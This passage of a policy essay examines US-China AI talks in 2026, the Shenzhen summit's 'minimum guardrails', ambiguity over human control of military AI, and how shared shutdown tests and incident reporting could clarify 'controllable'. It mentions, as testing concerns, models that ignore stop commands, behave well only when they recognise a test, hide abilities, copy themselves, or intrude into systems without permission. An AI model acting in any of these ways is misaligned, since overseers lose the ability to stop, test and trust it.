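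China's foreign ministry dismissed the call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". State media were less consistent. CCTV News described public anxiety in American society as having overtones of an "AI doomsday", but the same programme reported the Australian intrusion in detail and aired an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI, that no country wants AI to take over. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the official economic news site China Economic Net, insists that AI must be "controlled by people and serve people". It criticises countries that put up barriers to technology and trade, which it says raise the cost of innovation, but does not call for slower AI development.

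Trump also opposed a slowdown and said so again in a post on the morning of his talks with Xi, according to *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (The News International, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that at their meeting he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The two governments therefore agreed with each other and disagreed with the American company leaders. Chinese officials had to meet targets for AI use. They also had grounds to suspect Amodei's motives, because he has argued publicly since January 2025 for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. His proposal for a slowdown can look like a plan to keep China behind, even if he is sincere about the danger.

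The disagreement was more about the remedy than about the danger, since TC260 had itself warned about self-improving AI in September.

### Shenzhen and the November meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the next round to produce an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as well as a direct channel for serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that none of this committed the two sides to slowing down.

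Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not exactly what it was. Neither government has published a list of the guardrails.

The most concrete claim came from Bessent the next day. In the Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways:

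- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

These rules would apply differently if an officer ordered an attack by 200 drones and each drone then selected its own target. The last rule would be satisfied because a human was involved in launching the operation, but the first would require a person to take part in choosing each target. Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major", or whether a person who approves a target in two seconds counts as involved.

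People can also be "involved" in a decision without being "in control" of it. CCTV News recounts a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American analyst misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the intelligence again and found that AI had helped to write it. People were involved throughout, but they were acting on the chatbot's mistake until that officer checked.

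Xinhua's official account of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's general request that AI always remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions, so a Chinese officer who read only that account would not learn of any new rule. Beijing may well agree with Bessent's description, since it has endorsed human control of weapons at the United Nations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how such a rule would work.

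The two governments do not seem to have held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month when it published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), on the dialogue's agenda, on 24 November. By 5 December neither government had announced a session or published a result. They may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would "advance" the dialogue. If so, it produced no public definition of a serious incident and no reporting deadline, both of which Yuyuan Tantian had expected negotiators to discuss.

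Meanwhile, relations over chips were getting worse. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left these disputes unresolved. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

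### Two delegations and one word

Suppose two countries, North and South, sign an agreement that advanced AI must be "controllable". North takes this to mean that a model stops when somebody tells it to, while South takes it to mean that the state can keep the risk within acceptable limits. Neither asks for a definition, and both are satisfied with the agreement.

They then assess the same two models. One, which anyone can download, obeys all 1,000 stop commands in tests. North approves it, but South rejects it because a criminal can run a copy and has no reason to tell it to stop, and no government can withdraw the copies already in circulation.

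The other model fails to respond to 30 of 1,000 stop commands, but it runs only in one guarded building with no outside connection, where staff can cut the power. South approves it because the risk is contained, but North rejects it because it does not always stop on command, so each country has approved the model that the other considers uncontrollable.

The misunderstanding gets worse when North and South set up a channel for reporting incidents. If the isolated model receives 200 stop commands a month, it will fail to stop about six times. North expects an alert each time. South sends none, because the staff cut the power and nobody was harmed. After a year North learns of about 70 unreported cases and accuses South of cheating, though South believes it kept its promise.

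A few questions would have exposed the difference before anyone signed.

| Question | North's answer | South's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in control? | Whoever operates the model | The regulator |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model | Keep harm within a limit |
| What is measured? | The share of stop commands obeyed, and how fast | The likely damage |
| Who checks? | An outside laboratory with access to the model | Officials who inspect the company |
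| What triggers an alert? | A disobeyed command | Harm beyond the limit |

The delegations would also need to decide whether the reporting deadline runs from the incident or from its discovery, and what happens if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They could then write two clauses instead of one. The first would require models to stop on command and the second would require governments to be able to contain the damage if a model doesn't stop, though neither of the two models would satisfy both clauses.

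TC260 is concerned both about models that ignore shutdown commands and about keeping risks within limits, and so are American officials. North and South therefore do not stand for the United States and China. Ministries in the same government can also disagree over the two meanings.

A Chinese delegation might also have the procurement meaning in mind, which is freedom from foreign suppliers. In one commentary, China Economic Net both complains about technological barriers and proposes *anquan kekong* systems as a subject for the dialogue. An American who translated this as "safe and controllable" might prepare to discuss shutdown tests when the Chinese side wanted to discuss chips.

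### How far engineering language helps

One reason for optimism about the talks is that engineers can often agree on a measurement even when diplomats can't agree on a principle. Engineers in Beijing and Washington can, for example, use the same arithmetic to work out how reliably a model obeys stop commands. If a model obeys 300 in a row, a tester can be fairly confident that it disobeys less than 1 per cent of the time, because a model with a 1 per cent failure rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing so. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 successes in a row.

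But it depends on the tests resembling real use and on the model behaving the same way when it knows it is being tested. It also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. A rate of 1 per cent may be tolerable for a model that drafts letters but is far too high for one that controls a power station. Each government will have to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for more safety.

Testing is also not entirely neutral. China's existing tests of generative AI check whether a model refuses politically forbidden questions. If Chinese officials presented these as safety tests, American officials who helped with them would be helping to improve censorship. Other tests are useful to attackers. For example, a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid contains a lot of information about how to do it. Governments could more safely begin with tests of whether models copy themselves,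 obey stop commands or hide their abilities.

Monitoring is harder to share because an outside monitor needs continuing access to a company's systems, which would expose trade secrets and perhaps military work. Neither government is likely to give the other this access soon. They could more easily compare what records they require their own companies to keep, and for how long.

Incident response requires the least from the two governments. They can agree on a form that records the time, the type of system, the harm and whether the model is still running, without revealing how the model works. They could also practise with an invented case, such as an agent that starts on a server in one country and copies itself to one in the other. The exercise would show within an hour whether the two sides mean the same thing by "loss of control".

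As critics say, technical language can hide a disagreement, mostly when negotiators borrow the words without the measurements. A statement such as "The model stopped within ten seconds in 300 out of 300 trials" leaves much less to interpretation than the word "controllable" on its own, even if that word came from a textbook. Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This seems sensible because each government could state its requirements in measurable terms and enforce them at home, without inspecting the other's laboratories.

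### When negotiators blame culture

Negotiators who believe that China has a special cultural idea of control are likely to ask fewer of these questions, because they think they know the answers. The link between Qian's cybernetics and Chinese AI policy is too weak to justify that confidence.

Beijing did not welcome a slower pace, though an American who expects a nation of cyberneticians to favour tight control might have predicted that it would. An American who assumes that "human control" in Chinese always means control by the Party might dismiss TC260's concern about disobedient models as propaganda, and miss a chance to compare tests. Chinese officials who attribute American warnings to a national taste for doomsday stories make the same mistake, and will pay less attention to evidence that AI agents have already broken into systems without permission.

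Culture also changes too slowly to explain why governments signed one text and not the next. The United States signed the declaration at Bletchley but refused to sign the one in Paris fifteen months later. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul, and signed again in Paris. The change of US president and the content of each text explain these decisions better.

Knowing which ministry the other side's negotiators come from is usually more useful than studying differences in language. A trade official may want fewer restrictions on chips, an internet regulator may want control over content, and a general may want to avoid commitments that limit his choices. Each might mean something different by "controllable". Language differences cause trouble too, but negotiators can deal with many of them by agreeing on a bilingual glossary, which would need entries for both "super intelligence"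 and *kekong*.
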